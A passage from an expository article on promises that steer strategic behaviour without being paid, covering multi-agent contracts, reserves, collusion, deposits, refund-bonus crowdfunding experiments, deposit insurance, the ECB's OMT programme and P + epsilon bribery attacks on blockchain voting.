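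An agent with number 1 works whatever his colleague does. An agent with number 2 knows that his colleague has either 1 or 3, with equal probability, so the colleague works at least half the time and 20/9 is enough to make the agent work too. An agent with number 3 reasons the same way about a colleague with number 2, and so on up to 101. The expected total is 4.45, and it approaches 40/9, about 4.44, as the range of numbers grows.

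Uncertainty saves money because the required bonus rises faster and faster as an agent becomes more pessimistic, so splitting the doubt equally between the agents is cheaper than giving all of it to one. In the limit both agents get 20/9. A principal who can keep the offers private therefore does best to treat identical agents alike.

| How the principal gets both agents to work | Expected payment |
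|---|---|
| She sees each agent's effort and pays its cost | 2 |
| One person does both tasks | 2.22 |
| One agent sees what the other has done | 2.78 |
| Simultaneous work, trusting in the good equilibrium | 3.33 |
| Simultaneous work, unique equilibrium, private offers | 4.44 |
| Simultaneous work, unique equilibrium, public offers | 5 |
| Simultaneous work, unique equilibrium, equal public offers | 6.67 |

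The principal saves money only while the contracts stay secret. If the agents can show one another their contracts, the principal has to pay 5 again. Halac and colleagues suggest that this is one reason many American employers forbid their staff to discuss pay. It would also mean that pay transparency laws could increase the differences in pay between similar workers. The scheme is demanding for the agents, however, because number 50 has to follow a chain of reasoning that starts at number 1 and believe what the principal says about the lottery.

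Private offers help much less in the ten-player project, where they reduce the total from 18 to about 17. A player who thinks he is equally likely to be anywhere in the order has a one in ten chance of being last and gaining 1. Otherwise he fears a loss of 2, so he needs 1.7 on average.

Without commitment, secrecy hurts the principal. *Private contracting with externalities* (Miklós-Thal and Shaffer, 2017) shows that divide-and-conquer offers cannot arise in equilibrium if offers are private and an agent who gets a surprising offer still believes that the others got the expected ones. In the ten-player project, a player who expects all the others to join will join without payment, so the principal can secretly cut that player's offer from 2 to 0. Halac and colleagues avoid this problem by having the principal commit to the lottery in advance.

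A planner can also avoid discriminating between players when they are uncertain about the game's payoffs. In *Unraveling Coordination Problems*, the subsidies that make the desired outcome the only equilibrium are the same for identical players and do not make the desired strategy dominant for anyone. An overly aggressive subsidy may itself cause coordination to fail.

### Contracts for larger teams

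Computer scientists took up contracts on joint success in the 2000s. *Combinatorial Contract Design* (Feldman, 2025) traces this research back to the work of Babaioff, Feldman and Nisan on *combinatorial agency*. In their model, the principal also has to decide whom to hire, and the chance of success may depend in complicated ways on who works. Researchers look for ways to compute the most profitable contract quickly, and they usually assume that the team will play an equilibrium that suits the principal. Under that assumption, an agent's bonus is his cost divided by what he adds to the chance of success when the rest of the team works.

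Requiring a unique equilibrium can change how many agents the principal hires. Suppose success is worth v to her in the two-agent example. If she can count on the good equilibrium, hiring both agents leaves her v − 10/3, hiring one gives her 0.4 × (v − 10/3), and hiring nobody gives her 0.1v. She hires nobody if v is below 3.70 and both agents if it is above. If she has to rule out the bad equilibrium with public offers, hiring both leaves her only v − 5. She then hires nobody if v is below 4.44, one agent if it is between 4.44 and 6.11, and both if it is above 6.11. For a project worth 5, she therefore hires one agent instead of two if she has to rule out the bad equilibrium.

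Pay differences also arise when the principal can choose the equilibrium, because people differ in their costs and in what they add. *Equal-Pay Contracts* (Feldman, Gal-Tzur and colleagues, 2026) studies how much profit she loses if everyone she hires must get the same bonus. For a broad class of projects, the worst-case ratio of the best profit with individual bonuses to the best profit with equal bonuses grows very slowly with the number of agents n, like log n / log log n.

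Choosing among equilibria is also computationally hard. In *Sources of Complexity in Multi-Agent Combinatorial Contracts*, Ezra, Feldman and colleagues (2026) study a model in which each agent can pick any combination of several tasks and the principal recommends an equilibrium. For some kinds of project, finding the best equilibrium of a given contract is the only obstacle to a fast algorithm, even with two agents.

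The largest equilibrium is easy to find when the tasks reinforce one another. Everybody starts out doing every task, and each agent in turn drops any task that isn't worth his while, until nobody wants to drop anything. This equilibrium is the best for the principal as long as the bonuses don't exceed the value of success. If nobody works at the start and agents add tasks that are worth their while, the procedure finds the smallest equilibrium instead. Divide and conquer is the cheapest payment scheme that makes this second procedure end with everybody doing every task.

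When tasks are substitutes, a principal can limit the loss from bad equilibria by paying more. Bad equilibria are possible if agents choose among several tasks, because an agent may settle on one that makes a colleague's more valuable work redundant. Dütting, Ezra, Feldman and Kesselheim (2025) proved a "Doubling Lemma", which shows that if the principal doubles the bonuses that support a good equilibrium, and adds a little to break ties, any equilibrium the team settles into has at least half the good equilibrium's value. In the new equilibrium, each agent could add the tasks he did in the good one but chooses not to, so even the doubled bonus does not cover their cost. The original bonus did cover it in the good equilibrium, so the tasks must now add no more than half of what they added there. Summing these losses over the team gives the bound.

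*Black-Box Lifting and Robustness Theorems for Multi-Agent Contracts* (2025) extends this kind of guarantee to *coarse correlated equilibria*, which are patterns of joint play in which no player would gain by committing beforehand to one fixed action. Players who learn by trial and error may reach such patterns. The guarantee is weaker than uniqueness because the team's result may still be well short of the best.

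Yuan (2025), in *Costless Coordination through Public Contracting*, argues that existing contracts force a principal to give up low cost, equal treatment or openness. Yuan instead has each agent choose between two public messages. The principal then gets full effort without paying extra to make that outcome unique, using public contracts and equal bonuses for identical agents. In the two-agent example, this would cut the cost from 5 to 10/3. The agents must repeatedly discard dominated strategies, each relying on the others to have done the same, which is a stronger requirement than Monderer and Tennenholtz's. In return, the principal can observe each agent's message, though she still cannot see who works.

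## Mistakes, collusion and the reserves behind a promise

A designer who sees what everybody does can bring all ten players into the joint project without paying anything, but only by promising up to 18. That designer needs separate budgets for the realised payment, which is zero, and the exposure. A *hard budget* is a limit that the designer may not exceed in any outcome, so it has to cover the exposure even if the players never reach the outcome where the debt is largest.

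### How large the reserve must be

The exposure follows from a step in the proof of the cost formula by Monderer and Tennenholtz. Suppose the designer wants to make the target z dominant. Take any outcome x, and a player who plays his part of z in it while the others do whatever they like. His part must earn him at least as much as any alternative, so the designer must promise him at least his best gain from deviating in x. Call this gain Gᵢ(x). Players who do not play their part of z need no promise. The designer's debt in x is the sum of the gains, and the exposure is the largest such debt:

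exposure(z) = maxₓ Σᵢ Gᵢ(x), summing only over players i with xᵢ = zᵢ

If x is the target, the sum is k(z), so the exposure is at least as large as the cost. A designer who promises exactly these gains minimises both, apart from small extra payments that may be needed to break ties.

In the congestion game, the free target puts Player 1 on the fast provider and Player 2 on the slow one. The smallest promises for this target are 1 and 4. The designer never owes both at once, so the exposure is 4. If the target is both players on Fast, the designer owes each of them 1 when they both go there. A player alone on Fast already gets 6 and needs no promise.

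| Target (Player 1, Player 2) | Realised payment | Exposure |
|---|---|---|
| Fast, Slow | 0 | 4 |
| Fast, Fast | 2 | 2 |
| Slow, Slow | 8 | 8 |

A designer with a reserve of 3 can therefore reach the outcome that costs 2 but not the free one, even though the players' combined payoff from the game is 10 in the free outcome and only 6 in the other. If Player 2 can work out that Player 1 will avoid a dominated strategy, the designer needs a reserve of only 1 to reach the free outcome.

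In the ten-player project, the designer owes the most when nine players join and each is due 2, so the reserve is 18.

A designer needs to know more to calculate the exposure than to calculate the cost, because the largest debt could be in any cell of the payoff table. Overly large promises outside the target do not raise the cost, and the algorithm for exact implementation by Eidenbenz and colleagues sets them to infinity. But no reserve can cover an infinite promise, and every overestimate adds to the money the designer must hold.

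The exposure is zero only if each player's part of the target is already at least as good as his alternatives, whatever the others do. *Mechanism Design by Creditability* describes a "bankrupt" designer who can still implement some outcomes for free, but only if players believe promises that no money backs.

Some later models limit the promises as well as the payments. Zhang, Farina and colleagues (2023), in *Steering No-Regret Learners to a Desired Equilibrium*, study repeated play and cap a mediator's payment to a player in any one round separately from the total over all rounds. A constant cap per round is enough to steer the players to the desired equilibrium if the mediator sees their full strategies. It is not always enough in games with several moves if the mediator sees only the moves the players actually make, because a payment meant for a deviation may then also be owed when players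 follow the desired path.

*Equilibrium Design for Concurrent Games* (2021) and *Designing Equilibria in Concurrent Games with Social Welfare and Temporal Logic Constraints* (2023) count the whole schedule of rewards as spending, so the budget must cover the sum for every player in every state of the game. This is stricter than budgeting for exposure. Counted this way, the promises of 1 and 4 in the congestion game would need a budget of 5.

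*Blockchain Bribing Attacks and the Efficacy of Counterincentives* (2024) limits a briber's budget to a share of the value that the attack would destroy. Some limit is necessary, because a briber with unlimited funds can defeat any system whose participants follow their own interests.

### When players make mistakes

A promise for an outcome off the target costs nothing only as long as nobody makes a mistake. Suppose each of n players in the project stays out by accident with probability e, independently of the others. On average n(1 − e) players join, and all of them join with probability (1 − e)ⁿ. The designer owes 2 to each player who joins unless everybody does, so the expected payout is

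2n[(1 − e) − (1 − e)ⁿ].

For ten players, the expected payout is about 1.7 if each errs 1 per cent of the time and 7.0 if each errs 5 per cent of the time. At 1 per cent, the designer pays nothing about nine times in ten and close to 18 the rest of the time. At 5 per cent, the project fails in 40 per cent of cases, and the expected payout exceeds the players' expected gain of 6.0 from successful projects.

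When errors are rare, the expected payment due to mistakes is roughly the error rate times the sum of what the designer would owe after each player's lone mistake. At an error rate of 1 per cent, that is 1 per cent of 10 × 18, or 1.8, in the project. In the congestion game with the free target, the designer would owe 1 after a mistake by Player 2 and 4 after a mistake by Player 1, so the estimate is 0.05.

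Mistakes do not weaken the players' reasons to join when joining is the better choice whatever the others do. The scheme that pays nine players 2 each for their own action is more fragile, because the tenth player gets nothing and relies on all nine others. An error rate of 5 per cent is enough to keep him out, and the designer then spends about 17 on a project that is bound to fail.

### When players collude

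Eidenbenz and colleagues assume that players do not collude. If players can collude, a promise that pays nothing at the target outcome may tempt them to miss the target on purpose. Monderer and Tennenholtz's original promises in the congestion game were 10 to Player 1 if both pick Fast and 10 to Player 2 if both pick Slow. The table gives the total the two players receive in each outcome.

| Outcome (Player 1, Player 2) | No promises | Promises of 10 | Smallest promises (1 and 4) |
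|---|---|---|---|
| Fast, Fast | 6 | 16 | 7 |
| Fast, Slow (the target) | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Slow, Fast | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Slow, Slow | 4 | 14 | 8 |

With the promises of 10, the players can collude by both picking Fast, which gives them 16 in total instead of the 10 they get at the target. Player 1 gets 13 and Player 2 gets 3, so Player 1 has to give Player 2 some of his share. If he gives 4, they end up with 9 and 7, compared with 6 and 4 at the target. With the smallest promises, no outcome gives them more than 10 in total, so they can't gain by colluding.

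Player 2 may doubt that he will get his share, since Player 1 could keep the whole 13. But Player 1 can use the designer's method and make a binding promise of 4 to Player 2 if both pick Fast. Player 2 then gets 7 from Fast but only 4 from Slow, and the designer has to pay 10.

Generous promises can invite collusion in the project too. If the designer offers 4 instead of 2, nine players can join while the tenth stays out, and each of the nine gets 2 after losses. If they split the total of 18 equally with the tenth player, all ten get 1.8, more than the 1 each would have earned from a successful project. This collusion pays better than a successful project once the offer exceeds about 3.11.

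The smallest promises can still invite collusion. If the (Slow, Fast) payoffs in the congestion game were 9 and 1 instead of 4 and 6, their total would still be 10 and (Fast, Slow) would still be an equilibrium. But when both players pick Fast, Player 1 could now gain 6 by switching to Slow, so the designer would have to promise him 6 for staying with Fast. The players could then collect 3 + 3 + 6 = 12 by both picking Fast. A designer who fears collusion must check that no outcome, with its promises included, gives the players more in total than the target does. If one does, the designer can pay extra at the target to close the gap.

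Colluders also have to stop one another from breaking the agreement. *The P + epsilon Attack* (Buterin, 2015) describes a scheme by Andrew Miller against systems that pay people to vote on a fact. Each voter who sides with the majority gets a reward P. An attacker promises slightly more than P to everyone who votes for the false answer, but only if the true answer wins. Voting for the false answer is then each voter's dominant strategy, so the false answer wins and the attacker pays nothing. With 101 voters and a reward of 1, the exposure formula gives a required reserve of just over 50, because the attacker would have to pay 50 voters if the false answer narrowly lost.

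If the majority shares a fixed pot, the voters as a group could do better by letting the truth win by 51 per cent to 49. The majority would share the pot, and the minority would collect from the attacker. To get this split, each voter would choose at random with agreed odds. Buterin argues that if the bribe is high enough, each voter does better by choosing the false answer every time. Everybody then chooses it, and the attacker again pays nothing.

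### Rival designers

Suppose one designer wants Player 1 on the fast provider and Player 2 on the slow one, while a rival wants the reverse. Each makes the smallest promises that would work if the other designer were absent. The two sets of promises cancel out exactly. Each player gets 4 if the other picks Fast and 6 if the other picks Slow, whichever provider he chooses himself. One designer could tip the balance by adding a cent to each promise. If both play safe and add 1 to each promise, the payoffs are:

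| | Player 2 picks Fast | Player 2 picks Slow |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 picks Fast** | 5, 5 | 6, 4 |
| **Player 1 picks Slow** | 4, 6 | 7, 7 |

Each player now does best to choose the same provider as the other, which neither designer wants. If both pick Slow, each designer owes 5. The split outcomes are no longer equilibria. Either designer could still enforce the preferred split by paying each player 1 in that outcome, but the rival's promises have raised the cost of doing so from zero to 2.

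*Schelling Coin Bribery Bidding Wars*, a post on a forum for Ethereum researchers, considers two rivals who bribe the same voters in opposite directions. Each promises to compensate its supporters if they lose, so the winner pays nothing, while the loser may owe money to almost half the voters. Unlike in an ordinary auction, a higher bid increases only what the loser pays. This favours whoever can lock up more capital, almost regardless of how much they value the outcome. The post concludes that voting systems are safer if attackers cannot tell who might outbid them.

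The higher offer does not guarantee victory, because voters may gain most by backing the side that loses. The author suggests that each voter would choose at random, with odds in proportion to the two bribes. But voters are indifferent when the two sides' chances of winning, rather than each voter's odds, are in that proportion. If one side offers 4 more than the voting reward and the other offers 2 more, the first side must win two times in three. With many voters, this requires an almost even split, so the losing side pays close to the maximum.

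### Players who doubt the promise

Players may suspect that the designer will not pay. If they think there is a 50% chance of payment, a promise is worth half its face value to them, so the designer must double it. For the free target in the congestion game, this raises the reserve from 4 to 8 and leaves the realised payment at zero. To get both players onto Fast, an honest designer must now promise and pay 4 instead of 2.

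Bigger promises do not help if the players know that the designer does not have the money. Suppose the designer of the ten-player project holds 9 instead of 18, offers 2.01 to everyone who joins, and divides the 9 equally if it does not cover what is owed. If four players join, each is paid in full and gains 0.01. A fifth would reduce everyone's payment to 1.80 and lose 0.20, so no one else joins. In this equilibrium the designer pays 8.04 for a failed project. Everyone joining is also an equilibrium, but with only 9 in reserve the promise no longer guarantees it.

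The designer must also be willing to pay. Akbarpour and Li (2018), in *Credible Mechanisms*, call an auction credible if the auctioneer has no incentive to break the rules in ways that no single participant would notice. A designer can cheat like this when a promise depends on what other people do. If Player 1 cannot see what Player 2 chose, the designer can deny that they both picked Fast. A promise that depends only on a player's own action is easier to check, although it usually costs more.

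### Escrow and smart contracts

The designer can remove these doubts by handing over the reserve in advance. Buterin mentions giving it to a trusted escrow provider, who releases it under agreed conditions, or putting it in a contract on the Ethereum blockchain. A blockchain is a ledger that many computers maintain together, and a *smart contract* is a program on it that can hold money and pay it out under fixed rules. The designer can then no longer refuse to pay, and the players can see how much money is there.

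The designer then cannot use the money while the promise stands. At 5 per cent annual interest, locking up 18 for a month costs about 0.08. Even a zero-cost implementation therefore has this cost, which rises with the exposure.

To keep outsiders from influencing a game, an organiser can therefore try to raise the attacker's exposure. Buterin discusses a defence by Paul Sztorc in which voters put down deposits, and those in the minority lose more of them the closer the vote is. With 101 voters, a reward of 1 and deposits of 20, a voter on the losing side of a near tie could gain 21 by switching. The deposits raise the reserve an attacker needs from about 50 to about 1,050. A successful attack would still cost nothing, so the defence excludes only attackers who cannot raise the money.

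### Deposits by the players

The players can also put up the money themselves, in the form of deposits that they lose if they misbehave. A lost deposit is a fine, which Monderer and Tennenholtz's designer cannot impose, so the players have to agree to the scheme beforehand. Schwartzbach (2021), in *Payment Schemes from Limited Information with Applications in Distributed Computing*, sets out how it works:

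1. Each player pays a smart contract the most that he could lose under the scheme.
2. The players play the game.
3. The contract receives a signal about what happened, which may be wrong.
4. The contract returns each deposit, minus any penalty or plus any compensation that the signal calls for.

In Schwartzbach's example, a seller offers an item for 100 that is worth 50 to her and more than 100 to the buyer. She decides whether to send it, and the buyer then decides whether to pay. Without deposits, the buyer would keep the item and refuse to pay, so the seller does not send it. Schwartzbach adds an arbiter who rules on disputes and is right 90 per cent of the time. The buyer deposits 225 and the seller deposits 56.25.

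If the buyer pays, both get their deposits back. If he refuses, the arbiter decides who cheated. A buyer found to have cheated loses his 225, and the seller gets 6.25 in compensation. A seller found to have cheated loses 56.25, and the buyer gets 25. A buyer who received the item and refuses to pay therefore loses 200 on average, since 0.9 × 225 − 0.1 × 25 = 200, so paying 100 is better for him. Similarly, a seller who does not send the item loses 50 on average, while an honest sale earns her 50.

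The penalties always cover the compensation, so nobody else has to contribute. But the two parties have to lock up 281.25 for a sale of 100, and an honest buyer who refuses to pay for an item that never came has a 10 per cent chance of losing 225. The 25 he gets in the other cases makes up for this on average, but he may not like the gamble. If the arbiter is right only 75 per cent of the time, the deposits rise to 300 and 75, and they grow without limit as the arbiter's accuracy approaches 50 per cent.

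Schwartzbach also proves that a scheme can produce any desired payoffs only if the signal reveals essentially everything that happened. If the scheme must fund itself, the largest deposit grows in proportion to the loss the scheme must impose on cheats. His definition of security can also cover coalitions by requiring that every member of a group that deviates loses by it. The members then cannot make the deviation worthwhile by sharing their winnings, as the two players in the congestion game could.

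The ten project players could protect themselves by each depositing 2 in a smart contract. The contract would return all the money if fewer than ten signed up. If all ten signed up, anyone who then stayed out would lose his deposit. Joining would earn him 1 or lose him 2, while staying out would always lose him 2, so joining would be dominant. No outside designer would need a reserve, but the players would bear the cost of one another's mistakes.

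*Refundable Deposits* (Salizzoni, Mergoni Cecchelli and colleagues, 2026) uses deposits to support cooperation in games with a fixed number of rounds. In the prisoner's dilemma, players who know which round is the last will defect in it. They then have no reason to cooperate in the round before, and so on back to the start. In the scheme, each player may pay a deposit to a neutral intermediary after each round. The intermediary returns the money at the end, except to the first player who broke the agreement. The intermediary can never become insolvent, because it never returns more to a player than he paid in, but it must see every action and follow the refund rule.

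Suppose two players play three rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, in which mutual cooperation pays 3, defecting against a cooperator pays 5 and mutual defection pays 1. Each player values a payoff one round later at 90 per cent of the same payoff now. If each pays in 0.4 after the first round and 1.6 after the second, he has 2 at stake in the last round, exactly what he could gain by defecting. In the first round, the prospect of future cooperation is enough to keep him cooperating. In the second, he could again gain 2 by defecting, but the cooperation he would lose in the last round is worth only 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 to him. The 0.4 he has already paid in is just enough to make up the difference. Waiting for the refund costs him about 0.22 in present value. Paying in the whole 2 after the first round would cost 0.38, which illustrates Salizzoni and colleagues' point that an early lump sum is the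 most expensive form of collateral.

Deposits can also enforce bad agreements. In *Breaking Blockchain Rationality with Out-of-Band Collusion* (2023), members of a bribed coalition pay deposits to a smart contract that issues their instructions, and if the deposits are the right size, no member ever gains by disobeying. *Too Late to Slash* (2026) describes a contract for validators, who confirm the entries on a blockchain and risk losing their stake if they sign two conflicting versions of it. The validators lock up collateral to show that they will take part in a joint attack. If the plan is called off, they get it back and carry on as normal. If they go through with it, they all recover their collateral in full and none loses a stake, so they need no outside briber.

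## Experiments and cases of promises meant never to be paid

A promise can steer people at no cost only if they notice it, believe it and act on it. Economists have tested such promises on students playing for real money, governments and central banks have used them against financial panics, and attackers have tried them on blockchain voting systems. Some promisors never had to pay, while others paid a great deal.

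### A bonus for contributors if the project fails

Public goods such as dikes and lighthouses are hard to fund privately because people can enjoy them without paying. Under an *assurance contract*, contributors pay only if enough people sign up. This removes the risk of wasting money on a project that fails, but if everybody expects failure, nobody has a reason to sign. Tabarrok (1998), in *The private provision of public goods via dominant assurance contracts*, added a bonus, which the entrepreneur offering the contract pays to everyone who accepted if too few people do.

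*Making Markets Work Better* (Cato Unbound, 2017) gives an example in which a good is worth $100 to each person and the contribution is $80. Suppose the project needs everybody and the bonus is $5.

| | Everyone else accepts | Somebody else refuses |
|---|---|---|
| **Accept** | 20 | 5 |
| **Refuse** | 0 | 0 |

Accepting is a dominant strategy, so everybody accepts and the entrepreneur never pays the bonus. In the earlier ten-player project, the designer had to promise 2 to each player because a player who joined a failed project lost 2. Here the contract already refunds contributors, so a bonus of one cent would be enough, and with ten people the entrepreneur would owe at most nine cents.

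The argument works only if every person is indispensable. If eight of the ten are enough, someone who expects eight others to accept gets $100 by refusing and only $20 by accepting. Every outcome in which exactly eight accept is then an equilibrium, and the project still goes ahead, but people have no indication of which eight should pay. Tabarrok points out that this difficulty disappears if the entrepreneur can exclude non-payers, as with a toll bridge.

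The bonus also stops being free when the entrepreneur does not know how much each person values the good. Tabarrok works out the case in which each person's value is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. With 101 people and a good that costs nothing to produce, the entrepreneur does best to require 51 acceptances. The price is then 0.5, the bonus is about 0.5, and people accept if their value is at least 0.5. The project succeeds only half the time. The entrepreneur collects about 27 on average when it succeeds and pays out about 23 in bonuses when it fails, so the expected profit is about 2 on a good worth about 50 to the group.

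Larger groups make this worse. All the profit comes from the chance that exactly 51 people accept, because only then does the project depend on each of them. That chance shrinks as the group grows, so a hundred times as many people bring only about ten times the profit. (Tabarrok writes that profit rises in proportion to the size of the group, but his formula has it rising with the square root.) *Scaling laws for dominant assurance contracts*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gives a related reason to doubt that such contracts can raise much money. It is rarely possible to find many people who all value a good above some known floor.

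### Refund bonuses in the laboratory

Cason and Zubrickas (2017), in *Enhancing fundraising with refund bonuses*, tested bonuses set as a percentage of what each person offered to contribute. In theory, the project always goes ahead and nobody collects a bonus, as long as the possible bonuses add up to no more than the project's net value. Subjects responded to the bonuses in the predicted direction but departed systematically from the equilibrium. The departures fitted a model in which people usually choose the better option but err more often when the resulting loss is small.

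The fullest results come from *Early refund bonuses increase successful crowdfunding* (Cason, Tabarrok and Zubrickas, 2021), in which 280 Purdue University students used a simulated crowdfunding site in groups of ten. Each student learned privately what a project was worth to them, between 20 and 100 experimental dollars. The group had two minutes to pledge 300, and everyone could see the running total. Two projects were open at a time. The values in a group added up to at least 469, so every project was worth funding.

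In the version without a bonus, contributors to a failed project received only a refund. In the other two versions, they also received a bonus of 20 per cent, either on all their pledges or only on those made in the first minute.

| | No bonus | Bonus on all pledges | Bonus on early pledges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Projects funded | 74 of 170 (43.5%) | 133 of 220 (60.5%) | 154 of 230 (67.0%) |
| Average shortfall of failed projects | 86 | 29 | 50 |
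| Average bonus paid per project | 0 | 21.4 | 12.8 |
| Average bonus paid per failed project | 0 | 54 | 39 |

The bonuses raised the success rate by about half, and both increases are statistically significant. The difference between the two bonus versions is not.

The bonus nevertheless had to be paid in more than a third of the campaigns that offered it on all pledges. This is consistent with the theory, in which a bonus rules out the equilibria where people give up but leaves many others that differ in who pays how much. Pledges in failed campaigns usually came close to the target. With a bonus on all pledges, 94 per cent of campaigns reached a point where a single person would have gained by paying the rest alone, against 65 per cent without bonuses. But students tended to wait for someone else to pay, and half of these campaigns reached that point with ten seconds or less to go. When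 only early pledges earned a bonus, the median campaign reached it after 58 seconds, which left time to settle who would pay.

Who gains from this depends on who pays the bonuses. If the project costs the fundraiser 273 and the target is 300, an average campaign earns the fundraiser 15.4 without a bonus, 3.1 with a bonus on all pledges and 16.4 with a bonus on early pledges. In this case the early bonus slightly more than covers its cost, while a bonus on all pledges helps the contributors at the fundraiser's expense. If the project costs 250, the fundraiser earns 25.4 without a bonus, 17.0 with a bonus on all pledges and 31.8 with a bonus on early pledges.

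The early bonus reduces the usual payment but not the most a fundraiser could have to pay, although Cason and colleagues also say it greatly reduces that maximum. The maximum stays just under 60, because a group could pledge 299 in the first minute and then stop.

Smaller bonuses had less effect. An early bonus of 10 per cent raised the success rate only to 49 per cent. A flat bonus of 3 for anyone who pledged at least 30 raised it to 50 per cent, and a flat bonus of 6 raised it to 63 per cent. In a model where everybody avoids dominated strategies and values are known, a bonus of one cent would have worked as well as a bonus of 6. Real contributors respond to the size of a promise, so a designer should expect to hold a larger reserve than the model's minimum.

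The study is well controlled, but its participants were undergraduates who earned about $26 each, and the average bonus for a failed project was about a dollar for the whole group. It also reuses data from eight groups in *Donation-based crowdfunding with refund bonuses* (Cason and Zubrickas, 2019). Most of the evidence comes from a few researchers, including the inventor of the contract. Every project was worth funding, so the experiment could not show whether bonuses would also help bad projects get funded.

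In a later paper, Cason, Tabarrok and Zubrickas argue that fundraisers can signal to investors that a project is good by offering bonuses. The same offer would be more expensive for the owner of a weak project, who runs a greater risk of having to pay them. An experiment gave the idea some support.

The same three economists also tested the bonus in land assembly, where a developer needs several owners to sell and each would rather hold out for a better price. Marginal Revolution's *Breaking Ground* (2026) summarises the experiment, in which owners who agreed to sell received a bonus if too few others agreed. By the second half of the sessions, sales were 35 per cent higher than without the bonus, and groups met the threshold nearly twice as often. An owner still earned the most by holding out if enough others sold, so selling was not a dominant strategy. The bonus removed only the equilibria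 in which the project was sure to fail.

### Deposit insurance

Tabarrok compares the refund bonus with deposit insurance, as do Cason and colleagues. Diamond and Dybvig analysed deposit insurance in *Bank Runs, Deposit Insurance, and Liquidity* (1983). A bank lends for long periods but lets depositors withdraw whenever they like. If many withdraw at once, the bank must sell its loans at a loss, and the depositors who waited may get nothing.

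Suppose ten people have each deposited 100 in a bank. The bank's loans will bring in 1,300 next year but only 800 if the bank sells them today. If everybody waits, each gets 130. If the other nine withdraw, a depositor who waits gets nothing, while one who also tries to withdraw has an eight in ten chance of getting 100. Everybody waiting and everybody withdrawing are therefore both equilibria. A depositor should expect to do better by waiting only if they expect at most four others to withdraw.

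A government can promise that anyone who waits will get at least 101. Withdrawing never brings more than 100, so waiting is the dominant strategy. Everybody waits, each gets 130, and the government pays nothing. The most it could owe is 202, if eight people withdrew and used up the bank's money while two waited.

The guarantee costs nothing only because the bank is sound. If the loans returned 900 instead of 1,300, each depositor would get 90 by waiting and could get 100 by withdrawing first. Waiting would no longer be an equilibrium, and the formula for a single outcome gives a cost of 10 for each of the ten depositors, or 100 in total, which the government would have to pay even if nobody panicked.

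The US bank failures of 2023 involved both panic and real losses. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) insures each depositor at a bank for up to $250,000, from a fund that banks pay into. Silicon Valley Bank had bought long-term bonds that lost value when interest rates rose. In March its customers withdrew $42 billion in one day and asked for about $100 billion more the next. Roughly nine tenths of its deposits were above the insurance limit, so the FDIC's promise did not cover most of the money withdrawn.

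The authorities closed Silicon Valley Bank, and two days later they closed Signature Bank and promised to protect all depositors at both, insured or not. First Republic Bank failed at the beginning of May. The FDIC first estimated the losses at about $20 billion for Silicon Valley Bank, $2.5 billion for Signature and $13 billion for First Republic. Together these came to more than a quarter of the $128 billion in its deposit insurance fund at the end of 2022. It later revised the estimates and charged other banks a special fee to recover the cost of protecting uninsured depositors at the first two banks.

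At the end of 2022 the fund held about 1.3 per cent of the deposits it insured, and people trusted the promise largely because the US government stands behind it. That trust seems to have held, since the depositors who ran were mainly uninsured. It is harder to measure how many runs the promise has prevented. Banking panics became much rarer in the United States after Congress created the FDIC in 1933, but bank regulation and the central bank's role changed in the same period.

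### The European Central Bank's bond purchases

Government debt can have a similar problem. If investors fear that a country will default, they demand higher interest, which makes default more likely. In July 2012 the yield on Spain's ten-year bonds, the annual return that investors required, rose above 7.5 per cent. Investors also worried that Spain or Italy might leave the euro and repay its debts in a weaker currency.

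On 26 July Mario Draghi, the president of the European Central Bank (ECB), said the bank would do "whatever it takes" to preserve the euro. In September the ECB published the terms of a programme called Outright Monetary Transactions (OMT). The bank would buy a country's bonds with one to three years left to run, and it set no limit in advance on the amount. The country first had to accept a rescue programme from the euro area's governments, with conditions on its economic policy.

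Neither Spain nor Italy ever applied for OMT, and the ECB has not bought any bonds under it, but both countries' ten-year yields had fallen to close to 4 per cent by the end of 2013. The ECB had spent roughly €220 billion on government bonds under an earlier programme, from 2010 to 2012, without ending the crisis.

Altavilla, Giannone and Lenza (2014), in *The Financial and Macroeconomic Effects of the OMT Announcements*, estimated that the announcements lowered Italian and Spanish two-year yields by about two percentage points and left German and French yields unchanged. They measured how yields moved around the announcements, controlling for other economic news. Two of the three worked at the ECB, which had an interest in the finding, but bond prices moved sharply on the announcement days.

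Critics reply that other things were lowering yields at the time. European leaders had agreed in June 2012 to supervise banks jointly and to lend Spain up to €100 billion for its banks, and a permanent rescue fund opened in October. Governments were also cutting their deficits. Irish and Portuguese yields had been falling for months before Draghi spoke. These causes cannot easily explain a sudden fall on the day of a speech, but they may explain much of the slower decline over the following year. The two-point estimate is therefore better evidence of what the promise did than the whole fall from 7.5 to 4 per cent. From 2015 the ECB bought government bonds on a large scale under a different programme, so later yields are weak evidence of OMT's effect.

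OMT also fits the theory less closely than deposit insurance does. The ECB offered to buy bonds, which it might later have sold at a profit, so keeping the promise might have cost it nothing. It also needed no reserve of euros, because it issues them. Investors could instead doubt whether a government would accept the conditions and whether the courts would allow the purchases. The European Union's highest court approved the programme only in 2015, almost three years after yields had begun to fall.

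### A bribe for losing voters

The bribe that Buterin described in 2015 uses the same device to corrupt a vote. A blockchain cannot observe events in the outside world, so some systems pay people to vote on the facts and reward those who side with the majority. The attacker offers slightly more than this reward to those who vote for the false answer and lose. With a reward of 1 and a bribe of 1.10, a voter faces these payoffs:

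| | The majority votes for the truth | The majority votes for the falsehood |
|---|---|---|
| **Vote for the truth** | 1 | 0 |
| **Vote for the falsehood** | 1.10 | 1 |

Without the bribe, the lower left cell would be 0, and unanimous truth and unanimous falsehood would both be equilibria. With the bribe, a voter who is sure that the truth will win earns more by voting for the falsehood. If every voter reasons this way, the falsehood wins and the attacker owes nothing. The two votes earn the same only when the other votes are evenly split, because the voter then decides the result and collects 1 either way.

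Buterin applied the same reasoning to Bitcoin, in which computers called miners add blocks of transactions to a shared record. At the time, a miner earned 25 bitcoins for a block, but only if the other miners built on the same version of the record. An attacker who wanted a rival version to win could promise 25.01 bitcoins for each block on it, payable only if it lost. A reserve of about 150 bitcoins would be enough for a rival version six blocks long. Buterin acknowledged that Bitcoin had survived despite this, and suggested that enough miners may be altruistic to deter attackers.

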